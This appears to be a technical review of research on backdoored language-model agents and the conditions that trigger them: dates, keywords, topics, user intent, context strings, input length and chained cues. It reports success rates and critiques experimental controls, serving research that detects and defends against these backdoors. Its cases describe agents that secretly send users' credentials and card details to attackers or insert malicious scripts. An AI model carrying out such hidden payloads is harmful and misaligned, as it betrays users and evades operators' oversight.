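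A developer therefore can't dilute the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples by adding clean ones. The paper compares this with an earlier finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simpler backdoor in models of very different sizes during pretraining. The threshold of 750 is specific to one model, one payload and one training method, so it isn't a safe limit in general.

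Near the threshold, how well a model learns the backdoor depends on the random seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, the four seeds gave attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses, which measure how well each model fits its examples, were within 0.007 of each other. Someone who unknowingly fine-tunes a model on poisoned data therefore couldn't tell from the loss whether the model had learned the backdoor.

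An attacker also wants the backdoor to stay inactive when its trigger is absent, but the 90% criterion for installation ignores the false trigger rate. Pallakonda and colleagues counted an installed backdoor as conditional if the payload appeared on at most 2% of untriggered inputs. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 installed runs met this standard, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. The paper concludes that an attacker must stay within a narrow range, using enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor but no more than the number of benign examples.

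| Benign examples | Installed runs | Of these, conditional | Median false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With 795 benign examples, the typical installed model uploaded the credentials on almost every request in every year. It had learned the payload without the trigger, which makes sense because only the benign examples show the model what to do in other years.

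The paper's explanation is that the model needs as many benign examples as poisoned ones, but the table also suggests that it may just need about 2,000 benign examples. Of the 35 installed runs with at least 1,988 benign examples, 34 stayed conditional, against 4 of the 28 with fewer. The benign count alone therefore predicts which runs stayed conditional better than the comparison between benign and poisoned counts does. This isn't proof, because a cut-off picked after seeing the results will always look good. Which explanation is right can't be determined from this sweep. Training with 3,181 benign examples and twice as many poisoned ones would help, but the sweep stopped at 3,181 of each.

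Under either explanation, extra clean data helps the attacker because it keeps the payload from appearing at the wrong time without stopping the backdoor from being installed.

### Which rule the training data supports

A model can learn from paired training data that the year matters, but the data doesn't determine which property of 2026 matters. The *SilentCall* models were trained on clean examples from 2018, 2020 and each year from 2022 to 2025, and on poisoned examples from 2026. Several rules fit those years perfectly. The payload could depend on the string "2026" appearing anywhere in the input, on the current year being 2026, on the year being 2026 or later, or on the year being absent from the clean examples. It could even depend on the year ending in 6, since 2026 is the only one of the seven that does.

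Each of these rules predicts an attack success rate of 100% and a false trigger rate of zero on the researchers' tests, so telling them apart requires inputs on which their predictions differ. The table lists five such inputs and shows whether the payload should appear under each rule.

| Candidate rule | Date is in 2027 | Date is in 2019 | Date is in 2016 | Date is in 2025, but a file name contains "2026" | Date is in 2026, with the year in words |
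|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string "2026" appears anywhere | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The current year is 2026 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The current year is 2026 or later | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| The year is missing from the clean examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The year ends in the digit 6 | No | No | Yes | No | No |

No two rows are the same, so if a model followed one rule exactly, its results would show which one. The year 2019 is particularly useful because it falls within the range of clean years but wasn't one of them, so it helps distinguish a response to unfamiliar years from a response to late years.

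Pallakonda and colleagues did not test the *SilentCall* models on any of these five inputs. Their untriggered tests used the same six years as the clean training examples, and their triggered tests used 2026.

*Sleeper Cell* narrows the possibilities slightly more. Its clean dates spanned 2015 to 2025, so they included 2016. If the payload had appeared whenever the year ended in a 6, the false trigger rate would have been about 9%, assuming the test dates were spread evenly over the eleven years. The measured rates were below 1%, which practically rules out that rule. The results are still consistent with the other four rules. A test of unfamiliar years would need a year outside the range, such as 2014, and the researchers didn't test one.

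Both papers still describe the backdoor as if the model had learned a threshold. The introduction to *Sleeper Cell* describes an agent that turns malicious when the date "reaches January 1, 2026", and *SilentCall* refers to the system date reaching a chosen year. Imu and colleagues repeat this reading in their summary of the earlier study, where they call the behaviour dormant until the time condition is met. A threshold is a reasonable guess, since an attacker would probably want one, but no test with a date after 2026 supports it. Even the scoring rule in *Sleeper Cell* covers only 2026 and earlier years.

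If the model has learned to respond only to the exact year, the backdoor stops working at the end of 2026. If it has learned a threshold, the backdoor is permanent. If it responds to any unfamiliar year, an agent on a machine whose clock has reset to 1970 might start uploading credentials.

Results from another backdoor suggest that guesses about the rule a model has learned are unreliable. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a citation of one numbered section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to have learned a general pattern, roughly any technical authority followed by a section number. They tested 42 opening phrases, including the original trigger as a check, citations with other section numbers, versions with altered capitals, spacing or punctuation, and references to other authorities. The results suggested that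 the model had learned a narrower rule.

A similar test for dates would take 5,000 runs per model, 1,000 on each of the five inputs, with no new training and only small edits to the prompt. The results might not match a single rule, because a model doesn't have to learn exactly one. If the payload appeared on 60% of requests dated 2027, none of the rules in the table would fit, and the researchers would have to test more years to see whether the payload became gradually less frequent or stopped at some point. Some rules would also remain hard to tell apart. "A year later than anything in the model's original training data" might give the same results as "2026 or later" on all five inputs, and separating them could require training a second model with a different trigger year.

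### Dates in real deployments

*SilentCall* assumes that the attacker publishes a model and then has no control over the deployment environment, the user's prompts or the monitoring. That is a sensible assumption about someone who uploads weights to a public site, but it means the attacker can't make anyone put the date in the system prompt.

If a deployment doesn't provide the date, an agent with a date trigger could run throughout 2026 without producing the payload except by accident. Other deployments may give the date in a form the model never met in training, such as "6/10/26" or a count of seconds since 1970. The date can also appear elsewhere. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of an agent that sees a date in its terminal. A person would treat these as the same information, but whether a backdoored model would do so depends on the rule it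 has learned. A model that matches the string "2026" would miss "6/10/26" and the count of seconds.

The reported attack success rates therefore apply to prompts that resemble the test prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the agents using a backdoored model receive the date in the trained form, 30% receive it in another form, and 30% don't receive it. With a 99.6% success rate in the first group and no accidental payloads in the last, the overall rate would be about 40% if the backdoor never responds to other forms, and about 70% if it always does. Neither paper estimates how often real system prompts include a date, so nobody can do this calculation with real numbers yet.

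The choice of 2026 as the trigger year is also a problem, because it was already 2026 by the time both papers came out. Anyone who downloaded the *SilentCall* models in September 2026 and gave them the correct date would have triggered the payload at almost the first request, including during any test before deployment. An attacker who wanted the model to build a good reputation first would have to choose a future year. The training procedure would probably work for 2028 too, but the published evidence is for 2026.

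A date trigger also can't target a particular bank or government department, because the date is the same for everyone. After the chosen day, every request that comes with a readable date is triggered. An organisation handling 10,000 such requests a day would go from perhaps 30 uploads a day, when no requests were triggered, to nearly 10,000. Even without close monitoring, an administrator might notice that much traffic to an unknown server. An attacker who wanted to avoid discovery would do better with a condition that holds rarely, or only for the intended victim.

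This limits how far the near-perfect success rates can be generalized to other triggers, though it doesn't weaken the finding that a tool call can depend on a date. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that "any condition the model can read from its context" could play the same role, and give a region, an account and a topic as examples. The first two are plausible substitutes because a system prompt can state a region or an account name in its own field, just as it states the date. A topic is harder to substitute because the model has to infer it from what the user has written, and a researcher who changes the topic also changes the task.

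## Triggers in what the user writes or wants

Of the triggers in a user's text, keywords are the most like dates, because a program can find them by searching. Recognising a topic takes some interpretation, and recognising the user's purpose takes more. The evidence is strongest for keyword triggers, weaker for topics and weakest for purposes.

### Ordinary words as triggers

Back-Reveal, the attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, activates when a query contains one to five ordinary words from a specialist field. The attacker publishes a model as an assistant for that field, so most people who download it will use the field's vocabulary anyway. The researchers built assistants for livestreamers, for people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and for students of AI. They used the open-weight models Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo 12B, and gpt-oss-20b. One trigger for livestreamers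 was the single word "OBS", a broadcasting program. Longer triggers added "Twitch", a streaming site, and then "RTMP", a video protocol.

When the backdoor activates, the agent answers the question as usual, but it also reads the user's stored details and sends them to the attacker's server. The researchers counted an activation only if the log showed a call to read the details and then a call to send them.

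| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

The attack success rates cover nine combinations of model and field, and the false trigger rates cover the three models. At any length, the nine success rates are within 2.3 percentage points of each other, so neither the model nor the field made much difference. The backdoored models scored within 1% of the originals on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. These results are strong evidence that ordinary words in a query can control an agent's tool calls, though they come from a single team.

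Adding a word narrows the trigger because a query must then contain every word. For two words, the share of queries that qualify is

$$P(w_1 \text{ and } w_2) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1).$$

The last factor can't be more than 1, so the share can only fall or stay the same. How far it falls depends on who is writing. The researchers chose words that are much more common in the field's documents than in general text, and that tend to appear together in them. Suppose 30% of caregivers' messages that mention "memory" also mention "care", compared with 2% of other people's. Adding "care" to the trigger then keeps almost a third of the caregivers' messages and drops nearly all of other people's.

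The researchers defined that condition, but the models may have learned a looser one, such as activating on any of the words. The paper describes its clean training examples as matched queries without trigger terms. If they contained none of the words, no example taught the model that one word isn't enough. The false trigger rates are some evidence against an any-word rule, because longer triggers would have more chances to misfire under that rule, yet the measured rate fell as triggers got longer. Researchers could test this directly by including only two words of a three-word trigger and counting the activations.

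Five-word triggers do best on both measures in the table, but the paper uses two- and three-word triggers in its later experiments to balance reliability and stealth. A better reason to use shorter triggers is that they appear in more messages, which neither measure captures. Suppose that, of 10,000 messages to a streaming assistant, 1,500 contain a one-word trigger, 400 a two-word trigger and 20 a five-word trigger. At the average success rate for each length, the backdoor would activate about 1,430, 390 and 20 times. The five-word trigger's gain of three percentage points in reliability over the one-word trigger doesn't make up for having almost 99% fewer opportunities to activate.

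Each trigger pattern used 2,500 poisoned examples. With ten patterns of each length, that came to 125,000 poisoned examples per field, plus clean examples. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their date backdoor usually worked with about 1,000 or more. Keywords may need more data because they can appear anywhere in a sentence, while a year always appears in the same field. But the Back-Reveal team chose 2,500 to cover many ways of phrasing a query, and didn't present it as a minimum.

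The false trigger rates are less informative than the success rates, because the untriggered queries came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. An assistant for livestreamers will mostly receive questions about livestreaming, and many of those will contain one word of a two-word trigger.

### Topics

A message can be about a subject without containing any particular word. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, gave a chat model a bias that appeared only on a chosen topic. The model had no tools, so its payload was the content of its answers. The attacker picks a trigger scenario, such as "discussing Joe Biden", and a hidden instruction, such as one to describe him negatively. The backdoored model then responds as if the user had typed the instruction too:

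$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the user's request, *p* is the hidden instruction, ⊕ joins the two texts, and *X*ₜ is the set of all requests that fit the scenario. Nobody can list every request about Joe Biden, so the researchers defined the set with a description and had ChatGPT write examples. The training data included neither the description nor the hidden instruction, so the model had to infer both from requests paired with slanted answers. Chen and colleagues class this attack, among others, as triggerless.

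The researchers used Alpaca, a 2023 model with seven billion weights. They replaced 520 of its 52,000 training examples (1%) with poisoned ones. They then gave the model 200 new requests on each topic and used ChatGPT to judge whether each answer was negative.

| Topic | Original model | Model trained on clean answers to the same requests | Original model with the instruction typed in | Backdoored model |
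|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 0.5% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 4% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 8.5% | 25.5% | 32% |

The most useful control is a model trained on the same requests as the backdoored model, but with clean answers. It became no more negative, so the slanted answers caused the backdoored model's change. The backdoor also had more effect than typing the instruction into the prompt, which the paper attributes to the original model's limited ability to follow instructions.

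These percentages are much lower than those for Back-Reveal, but they don't show that the model missed the topic more than half the time, because some requests leave little room for the payload. For example, a question about which president Biden served under has a one-line factual answer, and the paper suggests that such questions are why the effect stopped growing beyond 520 poisoned examples. In the earlier formula, *d* × *c*, the chance of acting on a detected condition (*c*) is low here for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

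Measuring a payload that changes the model's tone also requires a baseline. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to be positive about Biden, and 93% of its answers were positive, compared with 82.5% for the original model. Without that baseline, the 93% would look like the paper's best result on this topic.

Training a model to show a bias in tone took far less data than training it to make a tool call. With 26 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 26%, and with 52 it rose to about 40%. One plausible reason is that a model can already write negative answers but has to learn an exact command with an unfamiliar address. The comparison with date triggers is loose, because Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as installed only when it reached a 90% success rate.

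Yan and colleagues checked that the bias stayed on its topic by writing contrast requests, which ask for the same kind of thing about a different subject. They report little effect on the contrast topics. They also trained a model to insert a harmless marker line whenever it wrote Python code. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems, and the original model never produced it for Python. Contrast requests are a good substitute for a paired design, which isn't possible for topics.

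It is less clear that the trigger was a topic. Nearly every natural request about Joe Biden contains his name, so a model that had learned to react to "Biden" would score about as well as one that recognised the subject. The researchers limited how closely the wording of test requests could match the training requests, but differently worded requests can still contain the name. Testing requests that describe him without naming him, or that name a different Biden, would help separate the two explanations. The Python result is better evidence that a model can respond to more than a name, because Python code is recognisable from its syntax even when the request doesn't use the word. The evidence for topic triggers is therefore moderate, and it covers only what a chat model writes, so it doesn't show how an agent would act.

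### Comparing word triggers with topic triggers

In February 2026, Das and colleagues compared word-based attacks, which they call syntactic, with topic-based attacks, which they call semantic. The word-based attacks put words such as "exactly" or "lorry" into requests about Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion. In the topic-based attacks, the subject alone was the trigger. They ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama-2-7B, another model from 2023. GPT-5-nano scored how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1. The table gives each attack's average score over the three topics and four proportions of poisoned data.

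| Attack | Trigger | Mean negativity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 0.13 |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Several words together | 0.21 |
| EmbedX | Words whose internal representation the attacker adjusts | 0.22 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37 |
| Plain fine-tuning on slanted answers | Topic | 0.21 |
| Preference training (slanted answers preferred to normal ones) | Topic | 0.29 |

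The paper concludes that semantic triggers are generally more effective at producing negative bias, with an average of 0.29 against about 0.22 for non-semantic triggers. Much of that lead comes from Virtual Prompt Injection, without which the semantic average falls to 0.25. The researchers suspect that this attack's advantage has little to do with its trigger, because GPT-4 wrote its training answers, while the other attacks used answers from Llama-2 itself, a weaker model.

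The individual results weaken the conclusion further. Plain fine-tuning averaged 0.14, barely above the original model, when the training data included any clean examples. Its score rose to 0.42 only when every training example was poisoned. That data contained no examples of normal behaviour on other topics, so the high score may come from a model that is negative about everything. The Composite Backdoor Attack averaged 0.18 when clean examples were present. Under that condition, with Llama-2 supplying the answers, words did slightly better than topics.

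Preference training's highest score, 0.61 for Joe Biden, came from a model that answered 21% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. The original model got 46%, and guessing would get about 25%. Three of the four preference-trained models for Biden did worse than guessing on MMLU, so their negativity may result from general damage to the models.

Das and colleagues measured bias, general ability, and how both changed after two defences, but none of their four measures was a false trigger rate. A word-based model might be negative about Biden whether or not the request contained "lorry", and still score the same as a model that was negative only when the word appeared. The comparison therefore measures how strongly each attack biases the answers, but gives little evidence about which kind of trigger a model follows more reliably.

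The attacks also largely failed to make the model more positive about the three topics. The lowest negativity score any attack achieved was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the original model, which was already fairly positive about all three.

### Sensitive information

The presence of sensitive information would be an attractive trigger for a thief, because the backdoor would stay inactive until the conversation contained something worth stealing. *Sleeper Cell* left this trigger to future work. A short program can recognise some sensitive information, such as most payment card numbers, which have a known length and a check digit. Other sensitive information can only be recognised by interpreting the text. For example, "Mum didn't recognise me on Sunday" reveals a medical problem without using any medical term.

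An experiment in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* comes fairly close to a trigger based on what the user wants. The researchers asked a web-browsing agent to buy two items from a mock shop and gave it a name and card to use at checkout. The agent ran on Qwen3-14B with unchanged weights. The backdoor was in the chat template, which searched the latest message for the labels that a payment form puts beside the card number and security code. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's card and contact details to the attacker's server before filling in the form, and the purchase then went through normally. In three trials on tasks that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing to that server.

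The trigger here was the labels on a payment form. The agent had the card details from the start of the task, but the backdoor activated only when the labels appeared. An empty form would also have activated it, but a card number that a user pasted into the chat without those labels would not have.

Four successes in four trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The small number of untriggered trials matters less because the template is an ordinary program that produces exactly the same text as a clean template when the labels are absent.

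Back-Reveal's medical keywords are a rougher proxy for sensitive information. Someone who mentions donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug, is often revealing a diagnosis in the family, but a pharmacy student might mention it when asking how it works. To test whether a model responds to the disclosure rather than the keyword, a researcher could compare its responses to "My father has just started donepezil", which reveals something personal, and "How does donepezil work?", which doesn't. Neither experiment includes this comparison, so both are weak evidence about whether a trained model could use sensitive information as its trigger.

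### From topic to intent

Topic is what a message is about, and intent is what its writer is trying to achieve. "Cancel my subscription" has the same topic as "Why has my subscription gone up?" but much the same intent as "Cancel my dentist's appointment".

Intent is the hardest of these trigger conditions to test because it isn't tied to particular words. A customer who wants to cancel may write only "I'm moving abroad and won't need this any more", which contains no request.

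Yan and colleagues propose a beneficial use of the same method: training a model to reason step by step whenever it is "performing reasoning tasks". This condition is closer to intent than a topic is, because it depends on the kind of task, whatever the subject. It is still broader than what a particular user wants.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* again provides the nearest evidence from agents. Its trigger aimed at software developers was the phrase "make it production ready". The test used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, with the model CodeScout-14B. In five trials without the phrase, the agent built a web application whose files contained nothing unusual. In five trials with the phrase, it prepared the application for release and added a link to a script on the attacker's server.

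The paper calls this a semantic trigger, but the template matches only the exact phrase, regardless of capitalization. It would miss a developer who wrote "get this ready to ship". It would also activate on "Don't make it production ready yet, I only need a demo", which contains the phrase even though the developer wants the opposite. Both points follow from how the template matches text, so neither needs an experiment.

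The backdoor is outside the weights, so these results are not evidence that a trained model can recognise intent. They do isolate the *c* in *d* × *c*. A program that searches for a phrase never misses it, so *d* is 1 and the attack success rate is how often the model carries out the payload. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, the same attack succeeded in 69% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Most of Qwen's failures happened because its reasoning dealt only with the user's task or ran out of space, although the 19% alone could be mistaken for a failure of the trigger.

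The study also controls for the wording of the trigger. The researchers tested 18 models with clean and backdoored templates, and with and without the phrase "please answer precisely". Average accuracy on factual questions was 90% with a clean template and no phrase. Adding either the phrase or the backdoor alone changed it by about two percentage points, but adding both reduced it to 15%. These four conditions separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the phrase, but they can't separate the phrase from the purpose behind it.

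Back-Reveal provides a different sort of evidence because it deliberately varied the user's purpose. Its training queries included how-to questions, troubleshooting and requests for recommendations, all containing the same keywords. That teaches a model to activate the backdoor regardless of what the user wants, and the high success rates suggest that this largely worked. In the weakest configuration, the backdoor failed on 5.7% of queries. If the test queries were divided equally among the three purposes and every failure fell on the same one, the success rate for that purpose would still be about 83%.

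### Separating the words from the purpose

To show that a backdoor responds to intent, an experiment has to vary the user's words and purpose independently. The simplest version has four conditions, with the keyword and the intent each present or absent. For example, a customer-service agent might be meant to carry out its payload when a user wants to cancel a subscription, where the obvious keyword is "cancel".

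| | User wants to cancel | User wants something else |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "cancel" | "Please cancel my subscription." | "Don't cancel my subscription, the missed payment was a mistake." |
| Doesn't contain it | "I've finished with this service, so stop charging me." | "Add my sister to my subscription." |

All four messages concern a subscription, so a difference between cells can't come from the topic.

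Many experiments would use only messages from the top-left and bottom-right cells, because people write those first. On those cells, a model that looks for "cancel" and a model that recognises the wish to cancel both have an attack success rate of 100% and a false trigger rate of 0%, so researchers could not tell from these results which rule a model follows.

The rules give different results when all four cells are included. The next table assumes that each cell has the same number of messages and that the user's purpose is the intended trigger.

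| Rule the model follows | Keyword and purpose | Keyword only | Purpose only | Neither | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Yes | Yes | No | No | 50% | 50% |
| Purpose | Yes | No | Yes | No | 100% | 0% |
| Both together | Yes | No | No | No | 50% | 0% |
| Either one | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 100% | 50% |

The keyword rule activates on half the messages from users who want to cancel and half from everyone else. The gap between its attack success rate and false trigger rate is zero, so the test correctly shows that the rule doesn't depend on intent.

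A real model will probably fall somewhere between these rules. Let *r* be the activation rate in a cell, with a first subscript of 1 if the keyword is present and a second of 1 if the purpose is. The average effect of each factor is then

$$\text{keyword effect} = \frac{(r_{11} + r_{10}) - (r_{01} + r_{00})}{2}$$

$$\text{purpose effect} = \frac{(r_{11} + r_{01}) - (r_{10} + r_{00})}{2}.$$

Suppose a researcher tests 250 messages per cell. The payload appears on 96% of messages with both the keyword and the purpose, 24% with the keyword only, 76% with the purpose only, and 2% with neither. On average, the keyword raises the rate by 21 percentage points and the purpose raises it by 73. The model responds mainly to what the user wants, but the word "cancel" also makes the payload more likely. If the researcher had tested only messages with both features or neither, the results would have been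 96% and 2%, which a model that relied almost entirely on the keyword could also have produced.

This design is needed even with a large sample of real messages. The keyword and the purpose usually occur together in real use, so a backdoor that responds only to the keyword can look like a good but imperfect detector of intent. If 90% of customers who want to cancel write "cancel", and 5% of other customers do, the backdoor will have a 90% attack success rate and a 5% false trigger rate without recognising intent. Messages with only the keyword or only the purpose could reveal this, but they are rare in the sample, and an overall average doesn't show their results separately.

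An attacker might be satisfied with a keyword trigger that catches 90% of the intended users, since it is easy to build and Back-Reveal shows that such triggers work. Whether the trigger is a keyword or the user's intent matters more to an investigator who has found the backdoor and needs to know which past conversations it affected. Searching the logs for "cancel" will find all of them if the trigger is that word, but if the trigger is the intent to cancel, the search will miss every customer who asked to leave in other words.

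The "purpose only" cell is the hardest to fill. Removing "cancel" isn't enough, because the model may have learned a short list of words such as "close", "stop" and "end". The test messages need wordings that never appeared in training, including indirect ones like that of the customer who is moving abroad. As with anger, labelling mistakes will make the rule look worse than it is. For example, a labeller can't tell from "How do I cancel?" that the customer is only comparing contracts.

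The evidence that a trained agent can use intent as its trigger is very weak. Back-Reveal trained its models to respond to words regardless of the user's purpose, and the chat-template attack involves no training. Neither result rules out an intent trigger, because neither study tried to build one into a model's weights.

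## Triggers in the agent's situation

A chatbot mostly reads what its developer and its user have written, but an agent also reads the results of its actions. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. Within a few minutes, the agent's input may include a list of files, the contents of several of them, an error message, the name of the machine, a notice that the agent lacks permission to write to a folder, and every command it has run so far. Any of this could be a trigger, even though the user typed none of it and may never look at it. Facts that the harness supplies at the start, such as the user's location or network address, could also be triggers, as could notes that the agent retrieves from memory.

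Context triggers let an attacker pick out targets that the request alone wouldn't identify. A student and a bank employee might both ask an agent to "fix the failing test", but their machines probably have different names. The evidence is stronger for context triggers than for intent triggers, because most published context triggers are still pieces of text or simple quantities that a program could check. Few experiments have used triggers that require a model to work out what kind of situation it is in.

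### Triggers in the request and in the environment

In 2024, Wang and colleagues distinguished two ways to activate a backdoored agent. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into the agent's instructions, which requires access to the deployed agent. In a passive attack, the attacker hides the trigger somewhere the agent is likely to look, such as a web page, and waits for the agent to find it.

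One study used an active attack on an agent that ran operating-system commands and passive attacks on two agents that used websites. It fine-tuned three models with two methods each, and half of the training data contained the trigger.

| Agent's task | Where the trigger was | Attack success rate | Payload on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system commands | A phrase in the request | 85–100% | 0% |
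| Online shopping | A particular product in the shop | 94–100% | 0% |
| Web navigation | An invisible button on the page | 91–100% | 0% |

All three triggers are single readable cues. The results show that a cue in the environment can activate a backdoor reliably, but not whether triggers work better in the request or in the environment, because each task used only one of the two.

The zeros for the two website agents are also less informative than they look, because the payload was to click the invisible button or buy the particular product, and an agent can't click a button that isn't on the page. A better control would put a similar but harmless button on the page and count how often the agent clicked it. The original models provide more useful evidence, as they never carried out the payload even when the trigger was present. The fine-tuning must therefore have caused the behaviour.

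Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft make much the same distinction in their 2026 study of newer models. A query trigger is in the user's request and selects a target before the agent starts work, for example by naming a company's code repository. An observation trigger appears later, in a tool's output or the agent's own text. It could be the name of a production database the agent connects to halfway through a job.

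The Lazarus method changes six or seven neurons that the model barely uses, so that they produce the payload once the trigger appears, rather than fine-tuning the whole model on poisoned examples. The attacker must therefore be able to alter the model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, a compromised account or development pipeline could provide that access, but Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use the technique.

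To test observation triggers, the researchers recorded agents doing ordinary tasks and chose a string that appeared naturally in about half of the recordings. For example, "credit card" tends to come up when an agent inspects payment records. They used the recordings with the string as triggered cases, and the rest, plus ordinary questions on subjects such as mathematics and science, as untriggered cases.

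| Model | Training examples | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

The Nemotron test had 2,169 untriggered cases, so seeing no payload is compatible with an underlying false trigger rate of up to about 0.14%. The limit for agents is looser. If the string did appear in half of the agent recordings, only about 1,000 of the untriggered cases were agent recordings, so the limit is about 0.3%.

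The triggered and untriggered recordings were not matched, because they came from different tasks. To check whether this mattered, Zeng and colleagues cut off each triggered recording before the string appeared and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at that point. In all three models they tested, the classifier predicted better than chance which recordings would go on to contain the string. The context before the string therefore helps predict it, and a backdoor might partly depend on that context. A researcher could test this by deleting only the string from a triggered recording and seeing whether the payload disappeared. The query-trigger experiments come closer to a matched design, since the researchers inserted a phrase into ordinary requests, but they still used different requests for the untriggered cases.

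The researchers also measured the success rates on recorded text. They gave the model the correct preceding tokens when checking whether it predicted each token of the payload, so the main results don't show how often an agent running on its own would carry out the whole attack.

The agent program, or harness, also affects a backdoor's success rate, because each harness expects commands in its own format. In a separate test, a single edit of Qwen3.6-27B, trained to work across many formats, predicted the complete command in 75% of triggered cases in one harness and 26% in another. In a third harness, whose format was absent from the training data, it did so in 40%. A success rate measured in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's rate in another.

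The best-known example of Lazarus is a change of date. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the trigger "can be as mundane as a date change", such as the clock passing midnight into 2027. Dates and error messages in a terminal are both strings in a tool's output, so both fit the definition of an observation trigger. But the success rates above come from tests of a string that was common in the recordings, not from an agent that worked normally for months and then changed at midnight. In the same article, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam says that the "sleeper agent" framing "gets ahead of the evidence". His criticism is fair for the date example, though the tests do show that a string can control what the model predicts next.

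### Length and earlier steps

An agent's input grows as it works, so the input's length roughly reflects how much has happened. Wen and colleagues first tested length triggers on models that sorted news articles into four topics. The payload was one of those topics, chosen by the attacker. Qwen-3 and Phi-4 chose the attacker's topic for every triggered input, whether the trigger was a minimum length, a range or an exact length. Gemma-3-4B chose it for 97% of triggered inputs when the trigger was an exact length. By comparison, a model with no backdoor chooses that topic about 25% of the time.

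The models learned only an approximate boundary. In another experiment, the payload was to reveal the system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. The backdoored model already revealed it on 15% of 60-token inputs and 35% of 61-token inputs. The rate was 75% at 65 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. Testing only untriggered inputs of 20 or 30 tokens would probably have missed these early triggers and given a false trigger rate near zero.

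Wen and colleagues then tried a payload that an agent could carry out, which was to email a long conversation to an outside address.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Trials in which the model wrote the email call |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500–700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78% |

With only 32 long conversations, a 95% interval for the last figure runs from about 61% to 89%. The trend is clear, but the conversations aren't matched. A long conversation usually has more turns than a short one, covers more subjects and contains more of the model's own replies, and any of these could have contributed to the trend.

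The researchers used a much better control for the news-sorting model, changing the position number attached to each token without changing the text. They used short articles of 30–60 tokens and a backdoor with a 90-token threshold. With normal numbering, the model gave the attacker's topic 24% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Doubling the gaps between the numbers raised the rate to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect. This comparison is even tighter than changing a date, because the inputs contain exactly the same characters. It shows that the backdoor responds to the distances between tokens, at least in that model. The researchers didn't repeat the test on the model that sent emails.

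Length says how much has happened, but not what. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) makes the payload depend on particular earlier steps. The agent shops in a simulated store, and the attacker wants it to buy the most expensive item. The first cue, *c*₁, is the rare string "tq" in the user's request. It leads the agent to take a first malicious action, which opens a page containing the second cue, *c*₂. Acting on that page brings up a third cue, *c*₃. The agent should take its last malicious action only if

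$$c_1 \in \text{request}, \quad c_2 \in \text{first page}, \quad c_3 \in \text{second page}.$$

The model doesn't have to infer anything, because its input still contains the request and the earlier pages, and so all three cues are available at once.

This study has the most thorough controls in this group. At the last step, the researchers tested all eight combinations of three cues, each either present or absent. When all three cues were present, the four text models took the malicious action in 95–100% of cases. With none, one or two of the cues, three of the models never took it. The fourth, AgentLM-7B, took it in 4% of cases when only the last cue was present, and in 1% or fewer with any other incomplete combination.

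It is less certain whether the three cues must also appear in the right order. The paper describes the chain as ordered, but none of the eight combinations includes all three cues in the wrong order. Such a case would be rare in practice, because the agent normally reaches the later pages only by taking the earlier malicious actions.

An agent can also have a false trigger rate of zero and still behave abnormally. The researchers had trained the models to go back when a cue was missing. When Llama-3.1-8B had the first and last cues without the middle one, it never took the malicious action, but it went back correctly in only 57% of cases. In the rest it did something else, which a user might have noticed.

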